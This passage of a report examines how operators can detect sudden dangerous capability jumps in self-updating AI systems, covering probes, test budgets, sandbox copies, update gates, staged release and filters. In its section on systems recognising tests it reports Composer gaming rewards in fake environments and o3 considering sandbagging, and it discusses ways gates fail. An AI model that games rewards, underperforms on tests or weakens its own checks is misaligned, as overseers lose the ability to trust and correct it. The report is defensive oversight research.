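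Partial credit can mislead when a system rarely reaches the step that testers care about. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) scored security agents at checkpoints along their tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing earlier findings mostly because it had failed to reach the state it was supposed to reuse. Suppose a system gets through the early steps of an attack in 5% of runs and finishes 80% of those, so it succeeds 4% of the time. If an update raises the 5% to 90%, success jumps to 72%, although the system was already good at the hard later steps. Testers could have anticipated the jump by starting some runs halfway through the attack.

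The obstacle may have little to do with the dangerous skill. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of CAPTCHAs and pop-ups, which can keep an agent's scores on web tasks low even as its other abilities improve. It also notes that an agent can show a dangerous capability in a run that it fails. Someone has to read the records of failed runs to notice this, which makes the probe slower and more expensive.

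Probes should also let the system keep its memory between attempts, if the deployed product does. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent that must pass $k$ milestones in order within $B$ attempts, with the same small probability $p$ of passing each one. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about

$$Bp^k,$$

but if it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about

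$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

These approximations hold only while success is rare, but the difference is even more striking beyond that range. With four milestones, 50 attempts and a 5% chance each time, an agent that starts over after each failure finishes about 0.03% of the time, while one that saves its progress finishes 24% of the time. An operator could therefore cause a jump by letting the agent save its progress, without improving any skill, and a probe that wipes the memory after each attempt would miss it.

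When even partial successes are rare, repeated sampling can reveal them, but it takes thousands of attempts. Sampling gives useful warning if the success rate climbs gradually from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but not if it goes from zero to 50% between two probes, because extra samples at the earlier probe would have contained no successes.

More probes also bring more false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 50 of them every week, and each has a 1% chance of going off by accident on each run. That makes about 26 false alarms a year, and if each one leads to a two-week reassessment, the testers spend the whole year on false alarms. The operator can avoid most of these reassessments by first repeating any probe that goes off, on the same day and with new tasks. If accidental alarms are independent, the repeat cuts them to about one every four years, while a real jump will still be there the second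 time.

Better calibration also helps. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of bank agents, the ten agents that had not drifted stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 times the corrected limit, while the seven that had drifted reached 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit. With such a wide gap, almost any sensible limit would have separated the two groups, so the simulation doesn't show how the monitor would handle borderline cases.

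### Where to put the tests

An operator with a limited budget has to decide how many tests to place near the system's current level of danger and how many at higher levels. Bova and colleagues simulated this choice. They measured the lag before testers detect a crossing and the bias, which is the average gap between the highest level of danger that testers have detected and the true level.

The simulated danger scale runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. If the tests have the same sensitivity $r$ at every level, the bias, meaning how far the detected level is behind the true one, settles at about $1/r$. If the bias is typically two units, the alert level must be two units lower than the worked example suggests.

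Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. They then made both much weaker above level 6, as if the testers had run out of money for harder tests.

| Tests | Lag, strong set | Crossings missed, strong set | Lag, weak set | Crossings missed, weak set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity throughout | 0.5 steps | almost none | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
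| Few tests above level 6 | just under 0.5 | about 10% | 1.27 | 40% |

When the harder tests disappeared, many of the weak set's late detections turned into misses. Its lag got shorter as a result, because the lag counts only detected crossings. When the threshold was beyond the point where testing became sparse, both sets missed more than 80% of crossings.

These simulations assume steady growth, but the same formula can be applied to a jump. The published figures correspond to sensitivities of about 2 for the strong set of tests and 0.5 for the weak set. If a system jumps from level 4 to level 8 between two rounds of testing, the strong set has a 99.8% chance of detecting the crossing in the next round. With few tests above level 6, the chance falls to 89% for the strong set and 50% for the weak set. An operator who expects jumps therefore needs tests well above the system's present level,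 even though the system will fail them for months.

But if testers spend their whole budget on those harder tests, they no longer see capabilities approaching the threshold, so they may conclude that danger is far away and stop paying for tests. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current estimate and harder ones. They also find that starting late costs more, because testers must build more tests in less time, with less information about the trend.

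The model assumes there are no false alarms and puts all danger on one scale. Bova and colleagues looked at two real testing programmes and could not work out their sensitivities from the published results. The simulations are a good guide to which gaps matter, but they don't predict how long a real crossing would go unnoticed.

A short lag also doesn't help if nobody acts on the result. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a separate barrier. Under a tight deadline, staff may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. Warnings would be much easier to dismiss if they came from a trigger that had been going off for 40 weeks.

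### Testing a copy that is ahead

Even if a jump has no precursor, testers could get warning of it if another copy of the system jumped first. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies through long series of sessions in a sandbox before deployment. Testers could write the sessions themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test what each copy can do.

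A system may learn from its own tests, a problem Barez raised in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay. Switching off learning during the tests prevents this. An operator can get the same result with a deployed system by testing a snapshot of it and then deleting the snapshot.

In the worked example, the sandbox copy has to be at least 28 days of experience ahead of the heaviest user, not just the average one. If that user has 50 sessions a day, the lead must be at least 1,400 sessions. Simulated users can run day and night, so this lead is feasible for short sessions, but it is much harder to achieve if a typical task takes hours and depends on a real person's response.

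A copy gives warning only if it develops in roughly the same way as the deployed system. Experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues showed that a model's development can depend on what it practised earlier, or even on the random seed. So testers need many copies with different histories. If 30% of realistic histories lead to a jump, ten copies have a 97% chance of including at least one that jumps, but if only 1% do, the chance falls to about 10%.

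Testers can also use extra training or better tools to make a copy more capable than the current model, as in the experiments by Snell and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. For example, they could give today's model the tools that users are likely to have in six months. These methods suit skills that testers already suspect, because someone has to choose the training examples and the tools.

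Developers can test a new training method on a small model before using it at full scale. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed trying better algorithms or data with far less compute than the leading model used. If the small model already outperformed the leading one, developers would know to expect a jump and could stop. He also proposed that training stop automatically whenever a test score showed a discontinuity. However, the small trial would miss an ability that appears only at full scale, and the automatic stop would catch it only after it had appeared.

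Researchers have tried parts of this approach, but Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandboxes are still a proposal for general-purpose systems. The proposal also includes using the recorded histories to train monitors that predict how a deployed copy will develop. These predictions could fail if small differences between the copies' experiences grow quickly. Even then, a sandbox copy that became dangerous would prove that the system can become dangerous, which is enough to justify stronger safeguards.

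### Holding each update until it passes

An operator who controls when learning takes effect doesn't need to predict anything. The system can propose a change to its weights, notes or instructions, but the change stays out of use until it passes a test. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) writes this as a simple rule. If $z_t$ is the system's current state and $u_t$ a proposed update, then

$$z_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\text{Apply}(z_t,u_t) & \text{if the update passes the gate,}\\ z_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

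If every update must be tested before release, users never get an untested version, so the lead time no longer matters. If testing takes two weeks, the update is released two weeks later. A 20-point jump in one update is no harder to stop than a half-point rise, and probably easier, because it is so visible.

The gate will still pass an update with a dangerous new skill if the tests don't cover that skill, use too few attempts, or fail to bring it out. Repeated testing provides some protection, since each later update is another chance to detect a missed skill. If each round of testing has an independent 20% chance of detecting it, there is a 33% chance that it remains undetected after five more updates. But misses usually have a common cause. If no test covers the skill, repeating the tests won't detect it, however many updates follow.

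Several products and research systems already hold updates until they have been checked. Cursor tests each new version of its Composer model before release, though it looks for lost abilities rather than new ones. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own code under review. The system takes a digital fingerprint of each proposed change before and after the review, so that nobody can alter the change in between. It also runs health checks and rolls back automatically after a crash. When almost all of the agent's unsaved work was deleted during one session, an existing rescue mechanism was activated.

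*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report on the health assistant Kicker, tests more directly whether a gate can stop harmful changes. The researchers wrote two deliberately risky edits to an assistant's instructions, such as encouraging it to accept reasonable offers without asking, and tested them with three models. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the edits or repaired versions of them, twelve because of risk and eight because the assistant became less useful. With Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits directly would have raised violations in 140 attack runs from 21 to 39 for one edit and 55 for the other.

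These offline experiments used simulated mailboxes and measured conduct, such as disclosing private information, rather than dangerous skill. The researchers say their gate offers no statistical guarantee of safety.

### What a guarantee would cost

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) works out what a statistical guarantee would require. The operator freezes each proposed update and tests it on fresh tasks. The update must improve at least one chosen measure by a worthwhile amount and must not make any protected measure worse by more than a fixed tolerance. For the protected measures, the operator always compares the update with the same reference version, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed over many updates.

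This design mainly protects useful abilities, but an operator can also use it to limit dangerous ones by scoring how often the system fails at dangerous tasks and capping how far that score may fall. If the operator occasionally replaces the reference version, each replacement adds its own tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points for updates and another 2 for each replacement, a system could gain up to 12 points of dangerous skill after five replacements and still be within the rules.

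Even a careful test will eventually pass a bad update by chance if it is used on thousands of updates. Lonkar limits the total probability of such errors across the whole series and allows the $j$-th update a share proportional to $1/j^2$. These shares add up to a finite total however long the series runs. The number of samples needed to test the $j$-th update grows only logarithmically with $j$.

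Suppose the overall error budget is 5%, there are two tests, and a good update clears each limit by 10 points. If a program can grade the answers exactly, Lonkar's planning rule requires about 3,900 comparisons per test for the first update and about 14,800 for the 900th. At one update every five hours, Composer could reach roughly its 900th update in six months. That many comparisons may be practical for short questions but not for hour-long hacking tasks.

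If the grading is unreliable, testing requires far more comparisons. Lonkar's method checks the grader against a more trusted procedure for each update, because an update may change the system's style in a way that inflates the grades. If the 10-point allowance is split evenly between the two sources of error, the first update needs about 15,600 comparisons, plus another 62,500 to check the grader. These sample sizes are sufficient, but a sharper method could need fewer.

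Lonkar tested the method only on simulated numbers. He ran 3,000 series of ten updates, with a grader that overrated new versions by 25 points. A gate that relied on the grader without checking it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of them. The gate that checked the grader accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 samples of each kind per test, its strictness also made it reject about a third of the good ones. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* suggests making the test stricter when a bad update could do more damage. This seems right, because a note about one user's preferred file names doesn't need as strict a test as a new skill for every user.

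Holding updates for weeks may also make learning worse. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer's short update cycle keeps the model being trained almost identical to the one that produced the data. Training on older data is harder and makes the model more likely to keep optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps. A two-week reassessment would take as long as 67 of these cycles. A practical compromise is to run quick tests on every update and full reassessments on batches of updates, but the quick tests would then have to catch any jump within a batch.

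### If the system recognises the test

A gate can fail badly if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Federico Cassano, research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently, for example by trying tricks to get a better reward. A model that tried to hide a skill would be a bigger problem for safety tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a capability test in its written reasoning, though it eventually answered honestly.

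Realistic tests help, and an operator with real sessions to draw on can make them very realistic. Reading the model's reasoning helps as long as the reasoning is informative. Fine-tuning a copy on the dangerous task also helps, since a copy that improves after only a few examples probably already had much of the skill. None of these checks is conclusive, so a long run of clean results from a system that can recognise tests is weaker evidence than a sample of that size would normally be.

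The learning system should also have no control over its own gate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that updates to the tests or the update procedure require approval from an authority that those updates can't change or replace. Otherwise, a system could gain a dangerous skill and weaken the test for it in the same update.

### Staged release and rollback

After an update passes, the operator can release it gradually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers: offline tests for regressions, stress tests in a sandbox, and a limited live trial with rapid rollback. In a shadow trial, the new version handles real requests, but users don't receive its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first.

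A canary release is good at finding faults that many users encounter, but it rarely finds a dangerous skill, because very few people try to misuse the system. If one user in 100,000 would ask for help with a serious attack, a canary release to 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. Its main benefit here is keeping the new version away from other users while testing continues. Lonkar adds that the system must not learn during the trial, because if it did, it would no longer be the version that passed.

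Rollback limits the damage after a mistake, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already copied or undo an attack. It can also fail to remove what the system learned. In a separate experiment in *Safe Personal RSI*, the researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After 11 minutes, an entry had reappeared, because the original conversation was still available and the assistant could extract the information again. The software had a more thorough deletion method, which this experiment didn't use. An operator who rolls back a dangerous skill has to remove the records it came from too.

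### When every user has a different copy

Holding updates for testing works best when all users share one system, because one test then covers everybody. If a million copies learned separately and each proposed one update a day, a quick test of 200 one-minute tasks per update would keep about 139,000 machines busy around the clock. A thousand organisations with one copy each would need about 139 machines. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would be much easier to test than versions for individual users.

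Testing a random sample of copies saves money but can miss rare cases. If one copy in 10,000 has crossed the threshold, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. A sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance, but finding one dangerous copy doesn't show which others are dangerous. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that self-evolving agents' failures to retain what they had learned tended to be concentrated in a few development paths. An average over all copies can look good despite such failures, so the paper recommends monitoring the worst results separately.

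An operator can do better than random sampling by choosing copies that have had relevant experience, such as those used in microbiology laboratories or by security researchers. This depends on knowing which experiences matter. It also means looking closely at what individual users have been doing, which many of them will not accept.

Another solution is to restrict what a separate copy may learn. It could remember a user's preferences and projects immediately, but any reusable skill would have to pass through a central gate before any copy could use it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that an update's success is evidence that it's useful but doesn't authorize wider use, and in the process it models, the operator can quarantine an update. But the line between a fact and a skill isn't sharp, since a detailed note about how to fix one program can also teach a copy how to break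 others.

Medical regulators have some experience with software that changes differently in different places. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers say in advance whether a device will adapt separately to each hospital or patient, and what local conditions justify this. It also suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go, and recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test individually. A general assistant that is free to learn anything can't meet that standard, but its developer could apply the standard to a narrower form of learning.

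Gated adaptation, proposed by Pacchiardi and colleagues, would instead limit how much a deployed copy learns. If sandbox copies have been tested for up to 1,000 sessions, a deployed copy that reached 1,000 would have to stop accumulating experience or return to an earlier state. This would keep each copy within the tested amount of experience, though not necessarily the tested kinds. Users would also lose some of the personalisation they had paid for.

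### Checks by the calendar

Full assessments on fixed dates are a useful backstop because, unlike probes and gates, they don't depend on somebody noticing a change or having the right test. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that this backstop is needed. A deployed agent's performance changed at times when its records showed no new release, so an operator who tested it only after releases would have missed those changes. The mix of people reviewing the agent's work had also changed, which kept the scores from showing a real improvement. Regular assessments therefore also need consistent grading.

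Calendar checks are slow to catch sudden jumps. If a jump happens at a random time between quarterly assessments, the next one starts about 45 days later on average. If the assessment takes two weeks and the response takes another, the whole process ends about 66 days after the jump on average, and about 112 days after it in the worst case. A calendar check can't warn of a sudden jump except by luck.

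The interval between assessments can vary. Hillebrandt proposed testing a model more and more often during training as it approached the previous leader's performance. An operator could similarly assess a deployed system quarterly when it is far from the threshold and monthly when one plausible jump would take it across. In the worked example, monthly assessments would begin at 30 points. This takes far less work than an alarm that never stops, but a jump could go unnoticed for a month.

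A calendar check is most valuable if it includes what the weekly probes leave out, such as new tasks, stronger tools and a few open-ended sessions with experts. Repeating the same probes on a larger scale would reduce noise, but it wouldn't find a skill that none of them measures.

### Safeguards before the alarm

All these methods can fail, so it makes sense to install some safeguards before any test shows they are needed. Karnofsky distinguishes cheap safeguards from ones that are expensive or take long to prepare. If quick, inexpensive measures can reduce a risk to a low level, a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger. Likely candidates include limits on new accounts, records of what the system learns, and a switch that stops all learning.

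Early safeguards should be separate from the part of the system that learns. A model's refusals are encoded in the same weights as its skills, so an update that improves its skills can weaken its refusals. Updating the model doesn't change an outside filter with fixed weights. But a filter that was adequate for a weak system may not recognise a more sophisticated attack, so the operator should test it against the output of a more advanced sandbox copy.

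If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Suspending accounts after a few blocked requests makes the filter much more effective, though it also locks out some legitimate researchers.

Burdensome safeguards are harder to justify in advance. Protecting a model's weights against a well-resourced thief can take years of preparation, and strict filters make the product worse for biologists and security professionals. But an operator can build and test a strict filter early and leave it off until a probe result triggers a reassessment. The operator then switches the filter on within the hour and keeps it on during the reassessment. In the worked example, this cuts the required lead time from 28 days to little more than the seven days between probes, so a margin of only half a point is enough if growth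 is smooth. If capability jumps just after a probe, users would still have access to a dangerous system for up to a week, with only the less burdensome safeguards in place.
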